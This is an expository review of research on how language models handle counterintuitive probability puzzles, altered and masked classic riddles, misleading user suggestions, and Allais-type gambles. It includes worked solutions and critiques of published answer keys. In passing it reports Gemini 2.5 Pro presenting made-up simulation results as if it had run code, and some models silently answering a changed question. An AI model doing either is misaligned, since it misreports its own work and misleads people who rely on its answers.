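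Avena and colleagues tested four models from American or European companies (Gemini 3.1, ChatGPT 5.4, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4) and four from Chinese companies (DeepSeek V3.2, GLM 5, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi 2.5). They ran each with thinking on, at medium effort, and with thinking off. Some of these comparisons may be between two different models, since the results also mention Qwen 3.5 Flash and Qwen 3.5 Plus. Such comparisons would not isolate the effect of thinking.

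Each of the 16 configurations attempted every problem four times, with up to 40,000 tokens per response, and its score was the average. Problems with several parts could earn partial credit. The researchers marked the counterintuitive problems by hand. For the standard problems, they used Gemini 3.1 to compare each answer with the known solution, then reviewed its marking. Most questions were open-ended, which made a lucky guess unlikely.

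The average score was 0.96 on the standard exercises and 0.59 on the counterintuitive problems. Nine of the 16 configurations scored above 0.99 on the standard set, while the best configuration on the counterintuitive set, ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, scored 0.84. Thinking made little difference to scores on the standard exercises, where there was little room for improvement. It helped much more on the counterintuitive problems, except with Mistral Large 3.

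Avena and colleagues also compared well-known paradoxes with masked versions that use a different story. Nearly all the models scored almost perfectly on the classic versions, except for Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. On the masked versions, performance fell by more than 20% on average. The weakest results came mostly from configurations without thinking, including those of GLM 5 and Grok 4.

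### The golden sheep

One problem looks like Monty Hall but has the opposite answer. Behind three doors are a car and two sheep. A billionaire would pay a great deal to get one of the sheep back, so the contestant wants this "golden" sheep, not the car. She can tell the sheep apart, but the host doesn't know that one is special. She picks a door. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door that hides a sheep, choosing at random if both of the other doors hide sheep. She sees the ordinary sheep. Should she switch to the other closed door?

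At the start, her door is equally likely to hide the golden sheep, the car or the ordinary sheep. What matters is how likely the host was to show her the ordinary sheep in each case:

- If she has the golden sheep, the other doors hide the car and the ordinary sheep. The host can't reveal the car, so he shows the ordinary sheep with probability 1.
- If she has the car, the host can open either of the other doors, so he shows the ordinary sheep with probability 1/2.
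- If she has the ordinary sheep, he can't show it to her, so the probability is 0.

Bayes' rule then gives the probability that she already has the golden sheep:

(1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0) = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3

She should therefore stay. In the classic Monty Hall problem, the same three numbers apply to different possibilities. Suppose she wants the car, picks door 1 and sees the host open door 3. If the car is behind door 1, he could have opened door 2 or door 3, so the probability that he opened door 3 is 1/2. If the car is behind door 2, he had to open door 3.

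| Game | Possibility | Chance of what she saw | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Car behind her door | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Classic | Car behind the other closed door | 1 | 2/3 |
| Classic | Car behind the opened door | 0 | 0 |
| Golden sheep | Golden sheep behind her door | 1 | 2/3 |
| Golden sheep | Car behind her door | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Golden sheep | Ordinary sheep behind her door | 0 | 0 |

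If the contestant in the classic game has picked the wrong door, the host is forced to open a particular door. In the golden-sheep game, what the contestant sees is guaranteed only when she has picked correctly.

The host's knowledge also matters. If the host in the classic setup doesn't know where the car is and happens to open a door with a goat, the probabilities for the three possibilities become 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so switching wins only half the time.

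People often explain the classic answer by saying that the contestant's first door had a 1/3 chance of hiding the car and opening another door can't change that, so the remaining door must have a 2/3 chance. This shortcut works because the host can always show her a goat, whatever is behind her door. It fails for the golden sheep because she always sees the ordinary sheep if she has the golden one, but only a quarter of the time if she doesn't. Seeing the ordinary sheep therefore raises the chance that she has the golden one from 1/3 to 2/3. A model that repeats the memorized answer "switch" doesn't work out how likely the host's action was in each case.

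Several models gave the stock answer, "switch". OpenAI's o1 likewise gave the stock answer to an altered Linda question, according to *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025). Avena and colleagues call the golden-sheep game a masked Monty Hall problem, but it is an altered one, because a correct solution to the original gives the wrong answer here. Recognising the original helps with a masked problem but can mislead in this game, so if the average fall of more than 20% includes the game, as it seems to, that figure mixes two effects.

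### Misleading suggestions

Avena and colleagues next added a wrong opinion, introduced with the words "My take", to the counterintuitive problems. They tried three ways of adding it and measured how much each model's score fell relative to its earlier score.

A wrong answer with no explanation, chosen to match the typical human error, reduced scores by 11% on average. When the researchers added a fallacious argument of their own, scores fell by only 7%, perhaps because a bad argument gives a model something to refute. A wrong answer and explanation that another model had produced earlier reduced scores by 34% on average, which would take a model from 0.60 to about 0.40.

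The wrong answer in this last version came from the best-performing model that had failed the problem. It may therefore have been more tempting in itself as well as better argued, and the 34% figure doesn't separate these two effects. It also isn't clear that the models were deferring to the user, since the argument itself may have persuaded them, as it might a person.

Every configuration lost some accuracy, and thinking did not clearly reduce the loss. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus did well on the original problems but lost a lot of accuracy when given another model's explanation, while Gemini 3 Flash lost the least.

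### Checking the conclusion

Avena and colleagues show that high scores on textbook exercises don't guarantee success on counterintuitive problems. They also conclude that current models are "not yet genuine probabilistic reasoners", but there are several reasons to doubt this broader claim.

The two sets differ in difficulty as well as in how misleading they are. One counterintuitive problem has two players check 100 hidden coins in different orders and asks for the ratio of their chances of winning. The published solution adds up nearly a hundred terms for each player, so a model could set up that calculation correctly and still get the number wrong. Avena and colleagues found that scores were higher on multiple-choice versions, partly because those needed less calculation. Measuring the effect of misleading intuitions alone would require standard exercises as hard as the counterintuitive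 ones, as in Meyer and colleagues' comparison of reflection items with mathematics questions.

Three of the 20 published answers are also open to dispute. In one problem, a thief takes two plants at random from 51 petunias and 50 orchids, and Bob "saw that one of the two plants was a petunia". The wording allows two readings. If Bob saw one of the two plants at random, the probability that both are petunias is 1/2, which is the published answer. If he learned only that at least one was a petunia, the probability is 1/3, because a mixed pair is twice as likely as two petunias.

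The second disputed problem involves two envelopes, one holding twice as much as the other. The maximum prize is a random amount between 10 and 25 million, and the larger sum is a random whole number up to that maximum. Alice finds 8 million in her envelope and considers switching. The published answer is that she would get about 8.06 million on average by switching, but this follows only if all the amounts are whole millions. If they can be any whole number of currency units, she would get about 7.93 million on average, which is less than she already has.

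The third problem is about a triathlon. Carlo beats Anna in 70% of running races, 90% of swimming races and every cycling race. According to the published answer, Anna could still have a very high probability of winning a race that combines all three. But to win, she must be faster than Carlo in at least one stage. If the percentages also hold for the combined race, the probability of that is at most 30% + 10% + 0% = 40%, so Carlo is more likely to win. The published answer depends on the unstated assumption that the athletes perform differently in the combined race.

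These disputes can't explain the whole gap. Each problem is worth 0.05 of the total, so giving every model full marks on all three would raise the average from 0.59 to at most 0.74. The disputes matter more for the best models. A model that solved the other 17 problems and gave the alternative answer to these three would score 0.85, almost exactly what ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking scored. One other problem has two accepted answers out of three possible ones, which may have raised scores slightly.

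Individual scores are uncertain because there are only 20 problems. The standard error of a score of 0.84 could be as high as √(0.84 × 0.16 / 20), or about 0.08. Repeating each problem four times reduces the randomness in a model's answers, but it doesn't make the set of problems more representative.

Avena and colleagues acknowledge that some of the stronger models recognised the original problems in the masked versions, so the measured fall may understate how much those models depend on familiarity. But a masked story can also be longer or harder to follow than the original, which would make the fall overstate that dependence. They excluded the two-envelope problem from this comparison because its changes required extra work.

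The overall average is also a poor measure of how reasoning models perform, because half of the configurations had thinking off. The study included no Claude models, used only medium effort, and predates the strongest models of autumn 2026. It acknowledges that some of the tested models solved most of the problems.

### Freshly generated problems

A different kind of test gives a much more favourable result. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) generated new problems automatically, so the models could not have memorised them. Each problem describes a fictional world with eight classes of protein. The prompt gives the initial probability of each class, the exact rules linking classes to experimental results, and the results so far. The model must work out the new probabilities. This is the same task as in the apple problem, but with more possibilities and more evidence.

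Filbry and colleagues tested three open models, two from Google's Gemma 4 family and one from Qwen 3.6, with thinking on and off, and compared their answers with exact calculations by Bayes' rule. With thinking off, the models were far from the correct probabilities after only a few experiments. With thinking on, their answers were close to correct regardless of the number of experiments. The models then reconstructed Bayes' rule correctly, and their remaining errors were numerical slips. Because the same models were tested both ways, this is good evidence that thinking caused the improvement.

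It also counts against general base-rate neglect. A model that ignored the initial probabilities would get wrong answers whenever those probabilities were uneven.

In a harder version, no exact formula exists and the answer has to be approximated by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need for a simulation but had no way to run one, and it reported made-up results as if it had run one. When Filbry and colleagues let it run Python code, it wrote a suitable program and its answers became accurate. Some errors on Avena and colleagues' problems could also be calculation errors that a code tool would fix.

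The two studies may also disagree because they test different steps. The protein problems supply all the inputs to Bayes' rule, while the golden-sheep problem requires the model to work out the probabilities 1, 1/2 and 0 from a story about a host who can't reveal the car. A model could be very good at combining probabilities but unreliable at extracting them from a story, especially one that resembles a famous puzzle. Researchers could test this by giving models the golden-sheep story in one condition and the three probabilities in another. If the models failed only with the story, the difficulty would lie in extracting the probabilities.

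Filbry and colleagues also tested whether three models follow the rule violated in the conjunction fallacy, which is that an event can't be more probable than a broader event that includes it. They asked the models about future events, such as a film's rating. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance that a film will be rated at least 95% and a 20% chance that it will be rated at least 90%. Betting at those probabilities would mean buying for $0.30 a bet that returns $1 if the rating reaches 95%, and selling for $0.20 a bet that returns $1 if it reaches 90%. This loses at least $0.10, because the first bet costs $0.10 more than the second brings in, and any $1 won on the first must be paid out on the second.

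Such guaranteed losses are called Dutch books. When Filbry and colleagues asked the related questions in separate conversations, almost every combination of model and probability rule produced a Dutch book in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked them in the same conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario out of 30 for Gemma 4 31B. The models can therefore usually follow the rules when they can see their earlier answers, but the probabilities they give in separate conversations are often inconsistent.

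Success on problems that can be calculated may not carry over to other kinds of judgment. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) compared reasoning models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families with similar non-reasoning models, or with the same model with thinking off. The study used 30 management scenarios to test six biases, including anchoring (the tendency to be swayed by an irrelevant number) but not the conjunction fallacy or base-rate neglect. The models answered on a rating scale, and Kraishan measured bias by how far their ratings moved between two versions of a scenario that should have received the same answer. The reasoning models were slightly more biased on average, though the difference could easily be due to chance, and longer thinking did not reliably reduce the bias.

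## Recognising a familiar problem and solving the one given

The models that answered "switch" in the golden-sheep game would have been right about the original Monty Hall problem. Knowing one puzzle cost them the other. More often familiarity raises a score, and it can do so in three ways:

- The model saw the exact question and its answer during training.
- The model practised that type of problem and learned a method that works for anything with the same structure.
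- Surface cues, such as three doors and a host, set off the stock solution whether or not the structure is there.

All three give full marks on a famous puzzle but different results on other problems. In the table below, a fresh problem is a new problem of the same type in the usual form, such as the price question about a potato and a camera. Masked problems, as before, retell a known problem as a different story. Altered problems keep the familiar wording but make the stock answer wrong.

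| Kind of familiarity | Fresh problem | Masked problem | Altered problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact question seen | No help | No help | No help, but no harm |
| Type practised | Helps | Helps, if the model spots the structure | No harm, if the model spots the change |
| Surface cues set off the stock solution | Helps | No help | Harms, because the model gives the stock answer |

A low score on altered problems doesn't prove that surface cues did the damage, since the altered problems might simply be hard. A fairer test retells the altered problem in a new setting, so that nothing in it recalls the original:

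harm from recognition = accuracy on the retold problem − accuracy on the altered problem

### Practising one question

Training on a puzzle can teach a model little beyond that puzzle. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) built a family of problems around one question: if Alice has N brothers and M sisters, how many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too.

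The question was published in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released the next month, answered it correctly almost every time, whether it was about Alice or Bob. But the model did badly on a closely related version that included both Alice and Bob and was not yet public.

To see whether contamination could produce this pattern, Nezhurina and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the original question. Its accuracy rose from about zero to nearly 100% on most versions of that question, and it also did well when Bob replaced Alice. It still did poorly on the version with both names. This shows that training on the question would have been enough to produce the pattern, though it doesn't prove that Claude had trained on it.

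The researchers switched to newer problems for reasoning models, ones that were less likely to have leaked. One is about male and female friends instead of brothers and sisters, and has six versions that differ only in their numbers. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 58.8% on it and OpenAI's o1-mini 52.9%. Both did clearly better than the largest conversational models, which stayed well below 20% across this problem and two harder related ones.

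Yet their success rates still varied widely between versions. That is odd, because a model that has worked out the rule M + 1 can apply it to any small number. In earlier tests on the original question, GPT-4's success rate ranged from almost 0 to almost 100% across four sets of numbers. Conversational models reliably answered control questions about the same families, such as how many siblings Alice has, whatever the numbers were, so they could evidently read the numbers and do the addition.

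Two closed reasoning models, o1-preview and o3-mini, averaged above 70% on the newer problems and varied much less. Nezhurina and colleagues can't rule out that OpenAI trained the two models on similar questions. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Puzzles with the difficulty removed

The retelling test comes from *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, which takes 97 well-known puzzles and changes each just enough to make the answer obvious. The paper calls the results "unpuzzles".

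One of the original problems has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The chameleons can never all end up the same colour, because the other two colours would have to reach zero together. Each meeting changes the difference between any two colours' numbers by either 0 or 3, so two colours can reach zero together only if their numbers initially differ by a multiple of 3. Here the differences are 2, 2 and 4, and none is a multiple of 3.

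The unpuzzle has 15 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, so each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, and all of them turn maroon. The retold version has 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, who change allegiance in the same way.

The researchers retold 64 of the unpuzzles, choosing those with answers a program could check. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the nine models they tested on this set, from GPT-4o (August 2024) to o3 (April 2025).

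| Model | Original | Altered | Altered and retold | Harm from recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 | 19 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 67 | 55 | 63 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 | 11 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 | 9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 | 6 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 | 5 |

All nine models, including those not trained to reason, did better on the retold versions, as would be expected if recognising a problem does some harm. The improvement was smallest for o3, the newest model, at 5 points. But that is only about three problems out of 64, too few to distinguish from no improvement.

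The researchers' selection of problems probably exaggerates the harm. They kept an altered puzzle only if large models got it wrong, and a retold one only if the model that helped to write it got it right. Even so, o1 failed 41% of the retold problems, which were supposed to be trivial. Perhaps a puzzle's structure can trigger the stock solution even without the original wording, or some of the problems were less obvious than the researchers thought.

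People marked the answers on the full set of 97 by hand. GPT-4o's score fell from 75.3% on the originals to 19.6% on the unpuzzles, o1's from 86.7% to 59.8%, and o3's from 87.6% to 74.2%. The markers also looked for material carried over from the original solution and found it in 38 of o1's 97 answers. Of those 38, 22 were wrong and reproduced the original solution almost exactly.

A model can also reach a correct answer through recall. On the altered chameleon puzzle, o1 calculated remainders after division by 3, found that they didn't rule out an all-maroon island, and answered "yes". The answer is right, but the remainders don't prove that the outcome is possible. o1 never mentioned the simple proof, which is to pair purple chameleons with yellow ones.

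### Where o1 left the question

The altered Linda question makes it possible to see the exact point at which a model stops answering the question on the page. The description of Linda is the usual one, with a sentence added at the end to say that she is active in the feminist movement. The options are:

- A: Linda is a bank teller.
- B: Linda is active in the feminist movement.

Solving it takes one step. The description states B outright, so B is almost certain, while A is a guess about her job.

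o1 began by identifying the question as a version of the Linda problem, which is true. It then set out the two options "in the classic form", with B as "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement". This is where it left the question. The real option B doesn't mention bank tellers.

The rest of o1's response would correctly answer the original question. It explains the conjunction fallacy and concludes that the answer must be A. But the conjunction rule doesn't apply to the altered question, because neither option contains the other. Someone checking o1's logic line by line would find nothing wrong after the second sentence. To find the error, they would have to compare the restated options with the ones given.

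Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, tried to measure this drift automatically. They split each model's working into paragraphs and used a text-comparison tool to classify each paragraph as closer to the solution of the original problem or to that of the altered one. Accuracy fell sharply only after about 40% of the paragraphs resembled the original solution. In wrong answers, the resemblance grew as the working went on. Some of that increase is inevitable, since working that ends in the original solution will look like it. Still, it suggests that models often start on the question they were given and drift towards the original one later.

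### Does thinking make it better or worse?

The studies seem to disagree about this. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles, changing the conditions so that the answers changed too. They report nearly perfect scores on the originals. On the variants, three human markers gave these scores to six commercial models, in versions released between October 2024 and May 2025:

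| Company | Newer or larger model | Score | Comparison model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3 | 59.7% | GPT-4o | 29.5% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.4% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.4% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.3% |

Five smaller open models scored between 22.1% and 49.7%.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues treat each row as a comparison of thinking with non-thinking, but the two models in each row differ in much more than whether they think. Results on individual puzzles are more informative than the totals. o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed, and missed only 3 that GPT-4o solved. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 37 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed, but missed 25 that the older model solved. The test that Jiang and colleagues used for Linda and Bob gives (37 − 25) / √(37 + 25), or about 1.5, for the Claude models, so the difference between them could easily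 be chance.

Jang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison and got the opposite result. They wrote 80 altered puzzles based on ten classic ideas, and 84 altered mathematics problems, 34 from the AIME (an American competition) and 50 from the MATH-500 benchmark. Each model answered every question 16 times. The table shows the accuracy of the four models that had a thinking mode, with thinking off and on, as of May 2025.

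| Model | Altered puzzles | Altered AIME problems | Altered MATH-500 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% → 37.2% | 43.4% → 29.6% | 47.1% → 30.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% → 38.0% | 42.7% → 20.8% | 53.5% → 23.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% → 52.8% | 50.7% → 46.7% | 36.0% → 32.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% → 65.6% | 52.2% → 46.1% | 49.8% → 48.0% |

Thinking lowered every score, though on the puzzles it made no real difference to Gemini.

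The mathematics results deserve much less trust than the puzzle results. Language models wrote the altered problems and the solutions, and a human annotator reviewed them. Jang and colleagues print six of these problems in full, and three of the six are faulty:

- One asks for the values of x that satisfy (x² + 2x + 1) / (x² − 1) = 2, given that x is not 1. The published answer is 3 or −1. But −1 makes the denominator zero, so the only solution is 3.
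- Another uses each number from 1 to 9 once, with a to f being six consecutive numbers, and asks for the smallest positive value of (abc − def) / (ghi). The published answer is 1/36. A smaller value is (1 × 5 × 6 − 2 × 3 × 4) / (7 × 8 × 9) = 6/504 = 1/84.
- The last asks for the least possible value of a + b when b can be any number greater than 1. There isn't one, because b can always be a little closer to 1.

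A model would lose marks for answering these correctly. If many of the other 78 are like this, thinking could have lowered the scores by making the models more careful.

The four puzzles that Jang and colleagues print are sounder. One is based on a famous puzzle about a full hotel with infinitely many rooms. In the new version, a garage with infinitely many spaces is only partly full, and the attendant has to find room for a new car. But the 80 puzzles are built on ten ideas, so one idea with a doubtful answer could shift a score by around ten points. The 30-point fall for Qwen3-32B is hard to explain that way, and there is no difference for Gemini.

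Jang and colleagues prefer another measure, which counts only responses in which the model understood the question. A language model judges this by checking whether the first 15 paragraphs of the working resemble the correct solution. The check may cover all of a short response but only the opening of a long one. This favours models with thinking off, so plain accuracy is the safer measure.

Comparisons between differently trained models are less consistent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 50.6% on the altered puzzles, lower than the conversational DeepSeek-V3 (54.0%). But Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 38.4%, higher than its conversational counterpart (30.2%). Qwen3 and Claude each did worse when they thought for longer, but that doesn't show that reasoning training as a whole makes models worse at altered puzzles.

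### Lures and practised solutions

Thinking can help a model with the bat-and-ball problem but hurt it on a puzzle that someone has made easier, because the wrong answer comes at a different stage. In the bat-and-ball problem, the tempting wrong answer comes first, and a few lines of algebra correct it. In many altered puzzles, a plain reading gives the right answer immediately, and the model reaches the wrong one only by working through a long derivation it has practised.

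In Fibonacci's rabbit problem, a pair of rabbits takes a month to mature and then produces another pair every month, so the number of pairs runs 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. Jang and colleagues changed the problem so that the rabbits are "permanently infertile", which means the population never grows. A model without reasoning training gave that answer. A reasoning model rejected that reading as trivial, assumed the rabbits were only temporarily infertile, and derived the Fibonacci sequence.

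Shortening a model's reasoning can raise its accuracy on altered problems while lowering it on the originals. When Jang and colleagues cut Qwen3-32B off after 2,000 tokens, its accuracy rose from 29.6% to 51.5% on the altered AIME problems and fell from 72.8% to 28.7% on the original ones. The faulty answers make the exact size of the rise doubtful. More reasoning can also help on altered problems. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 26.5% on the altered MATH-500 problems at low effort and 38.5% at high effort.

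Reinforcement learning could encourage models to look for a harder problem than the one given. Since a model learns nothing from questions it always gets right, trivial questions drop out of training, and the rest tend to reward elaborate solutions. A model trained this way has had little practice at noticing when a question already states its answer. This is only a plausible guess, since nobody in these studies varied the training to test it, and Jang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which part of the training is responsible.

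If this is right, reasoning training should help most when the tempting answer is a quick guess, and least when it is itself a piece of reasoning. The scores above fit that reasonably well, but they come from models that are at least a year old. The stock answers in the golden-sheep game show that the problem still existed in 2026, but not how common it is in the strongest current models.

### Are altered puzzles a fair test?

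A model could fail an altered puzzle because the puzzle is bad, as some of the variants in *PHANTOM RECALL* clearly are. In one, a man calls his dog from across a river on a hot, rainy day. The dog crosses without using the bridge and without getting "a single fur wet", while the man gets soaked. The solver has to explain how the dog did it. The official answer is that the dog is bald, and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues told the markers to accept only answers that matched it, however plausible the alternatives were.

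Another riddle shows that a model can be wrong even when the official answer is doubtful. A condemned man must choose between a room "full of fireplace of raging fires", a room of trained shooters with loaded guns, and a room of lions that haven't eaten for three days. In the original, the lions haven't eaten for three years, so they are dead. GPT, Gemini and Claude all chose the lions and explained that they would be dead or harmless after three days. This is clearly the answer to the original riddle, and it is wrong here because lions are still dangerous after three days without food. The official answer is that the fire is safe because it is in a fireplace, but this depends on a phrase that barely makes sense.

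The right response is less clear when the altered wording might be a typing error. In a classic puzzle, three ants sit at the corners of a triangle and each picks a direction at random. They avoid a head-on collision only if all go clockwise or all go anticlockwise, which is 2 of the 8 possible combinations, so the probability of a collision is 3/4. In the altered version, "all the ants randomly pick the clockwise direction", so the probability is 0. GPT, Gemini and Claude all answered 3/4.

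Changing the question may have been reasonable. It is strange to say that ants randomly pick a direction when the direction is fixed, and to ask for a probability that is plainly zero, so a person might well conclude that the writer had garbled the original. One of the three models wrote that it was reading the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". The other two made the same change without mentioning it, which is worse because the reader can't tell that they answered a different question. The most useful reply would say that the answer is 0 as written, or 3/4 if each ant chooses at random. Marking only the final answer gives no credit for pointing out the problem.

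Jang and colleagues tested the typing-error explanation by telling Qwen3-32B, in three different ways, that the problem contained no errors and that it must follow the instructions. They conclude that the model kept falling back on familiar solutions, but the most effective wording raised its accuracy on the altered AIME problems from 29.6% to 42.7%, almost exactly what it scored with thinking off. On the altered MATH-500 problems, accuracy rose from 30.6% to 40.5%, closing about 60% of the gap to its score with thinking off. These figures are rough because there were only four attempts per question and the answer key was unreliable, but suspicion of errors seems to explain a good part of the accuracy this model lost with thinking on.

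Assuming that the question contains a mistake can't excuse every wrong answer. Nobody writes "permanently infertile" by accident when they mean "temporarily". The altered Linda question also contains nothing that looks like a mistake, and o1 didn't claim to have found one.

People misread familiar questions too. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although the ark was Noah's. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues state that models do significantly worse than humans on their variants, but they report no human scores. The "human accuracy" in their results is the models' accuracy as judged by human markers. The other studies of altered puzzles here describe their problems as easy for people, also without giving a human score. A fair comparison would use people who know the original puzzles well, because someone who has never seen the Linda problem, for example,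 has no stock answer to resist.

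## Allais-type gambles and the independence axiom

The gambles devised by the French economist Maurice Allais have no right answers, unlike the problems discussed so far, which had them even if some of the published answer keys were wrong. Allais offered people two choices, each between two reasonable options. According to expected utility theory, a person can go wrong only by choosing an option in one that is inconsistent with her choice in the other.

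The rule at stake is the independence axiom. Someone who prefers gamble L to gamble M must keep that preference after mixing each of them with the same third gamble, N, in the same proportion:

L ≻ M if and only if αL + (1 − α)N ≻ αM + (1 − α)N

The symbol ≻ marks a preference for the gamble on its left, and αL + (1 − α)N means playing L with probability α and N otherwise. *Additive consistency of risk measures and its application to risk-averse routing* (2013) gives an everyday example of the independence axiom. A driver prefers route X to route Y, but she must first cross a bridge that may be closed to reach either one. If it is closed, she has to take the same long detour whichever route she had planned, so the chance of a closed bridge gives her no reason to start preferring Y.

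### Two choices, four possible pairs

Kahneman and Tversky published a version of Allais's choices with modest sums in 1979. In dollars, the first choice is between A and B:

- A: $2,400 for certain.
- B: a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing.

The second choice is between C and D:

- C: a 34% chance of $2,400, otherwise nothing.
- D: a 33% chance of $2,500, otherwise nothing.

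People commonly choose A and D. A removes the small risk of ending up with nothing. In the second choice, both gambles will probably pay nothing, so the larger prize seems worth a chance of winning that is one percentage point lower.

It helps to imagine a draw from 100 numbered tickets, which is how *On rereading Savage* (2021) lays out Allais's original bets:

| Option | Tickets 1–33 | Ticket 34 | Tickets 35–100 |
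|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| B | $2,500 | $0 | $2,400 |
| C | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |
| D | $2,500 | $0 | $0 |

On the first 34 tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. The two choices differ only in what tickets 35 to 100 pay. Within each choice, those tickets pay the same whichever option the person takes, so under the independence axiom they should not affect which option the person prefers.

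The algebra makes the conflict exact. Let u be the value a person puts on a sum of money, with u(0) = 0. If she maximises expected utility and chooses A over B, then

u(2,400) > 0.33u(2,500) + 0.66u(2,400)

Subtracting 0.66u(2,400) from both sides leaves 0.34u(2,400) > 0.33u(2,500). But choosing D over C requires 0.34u(2,400) < 0.33u(2,500), so no utility function can satisfy both.

| Pair | First choice requires | Second choice requires | Coherent? |
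|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.34u(2,400) > 0.33u(2,500) | the same | Yes |
| B and D | 0.34u(2,400) < 0.33u(2,500) | the same | Yes |
| A and D (common in people) | 0.34u(2,400) > 0.33u(2,500) | the opposite | No |
| B and C | 0.34u(2,400) < 0.33u(2,500) | the opposite | No |

The chooser who values money by its square root takes A and C, since 0.34 × √2,400 is about 16.7 and 0.33 × √2,500 is 16.5. A risk-neutral chooser takes B and D, because B has an expected value of $2,409 against $2,400 for A, and D has $825 against $816 for C. The difference is $9 both times because the 66 shared tickets add the same amount to both options in each pair.

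A language model that correctly multiplies payoffs by probabilities and picks the gamble with the larger total will never violate the independence axiom, whether or not it has a real attitude to risk. Passing the test is therefore as consistent with a habit of calculating expected values as with a considered willingness to take risks.

### Is the human pattern a mistake?

*On rereading Savage* reports that Paul Samuelson, Milton Friedman and Kenneth Arrow violated expected utility theory when Allais presented his bets at a meeting in 1952. All three later won the Nobel prize in economics. Their choices could still have been mistaken, but trouble with percentages is unlikely to explain them.

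One defence is that the two zeros in the table are different experiences. Someone who chooses B and draws ticket 34 has given up a certain $2,400, whereas someone who draws the same ticket after choosing D was probably going to get nothing anyway. If the regret is part of the outcome, the algebra above should not assign both zeros the same value. But anyone allowed to redescribe outcomes this finely can make almost any pair of choices coherent. A bolder defence rejects the axiom and holds that a person may reasonably care about the gamble as a whole, including whether it offers certainty, and not just about each ticket separately.

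The standard reply is that such a person can lose money for certain. Suppose she prefers D to C, and also prefers a sure $2,400 to a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500. She starts with C and pays $1 to exchange it for D. Someone then looks at the ticket and tells her whether it is among the first 34. If it isn't, she wins nothing and has lost $1. If it is, D has become a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500, so she pays another dollar to exchange it for a sure $2,400. C would have paid her the same $2,400 on those tickets, so she is $2 poorer than if she had kept it.

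Economists call such a sequence of trades a money pump, and *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites earlier research that found language models vulnerable to money pumps. A person can avoid this one by foreseeing the second trade and refusing the first, or by sticking to her original plan. The argument therefore applies most strongly to a chooser who answers each question with no memory of the last, as language models usually do with such questions.

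### When noise looks like a violation

People and language models often answer the same question differently the second time, which complicates Allais tests. The problem is easiest to see in the common ratio test, an Allais test in which the chooser first decides between a sure sum and a gamble, then decides again after both probabilities are reduced by the same factor.

Take $3,000 for certain against an 80% chance of $4,000. Divide both probabilities by four, and the second choice is a 25% chance of $3,000 against a 20% chance of $4,000. Suppose a chooser values $3,000 at 3,000 units and $4,000 at 3,500, because the last thousand matters less to her. Her advantage for the safer option is:

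- First choice: 3,000 − 0.8 × 3,500 = 200 units
- Second choice: 0.25 × 3,000 − 0.2 × 3,500 = 50 units

She prefers the safer option both times, as the axiom requires. The advantage shrinks only because the probabilities do.

Now add noise. Let the probability that she picks the safer option follow a logistic curve with a sensitivity of 0.01 per unit:

P(safer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.01 × advantage))

She then picks the safer option 88% of the time in the first choice and 62% in the second. An experimenter comparing these rates would report the classic Allais effect, even though her underlying preferences don't violate the independence axiom. If her errors in the two choices are unrelated, about 33% of her pairs of choices show the human pattern (safe first, then risky) and about 7% show the reverse.

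Greater sensitivity makes her more decisive, so that she gives the same answer more often when a question comes up again. Her preferences stay the same in every row of this table:

| Sensitivity per unit | Safer option, first choice | Safer option, second choice | Pairs that look like violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure guessing) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 88% | 62% | 41% |
| 0.02 | 98% | 73% | 28% |
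| 0.05 | over 99% | 92% | 8% |

A more decisive language model can look far more rational than another with the same preferences. A reasoning model may well be more decisive simply because it works out both expected values before answering.

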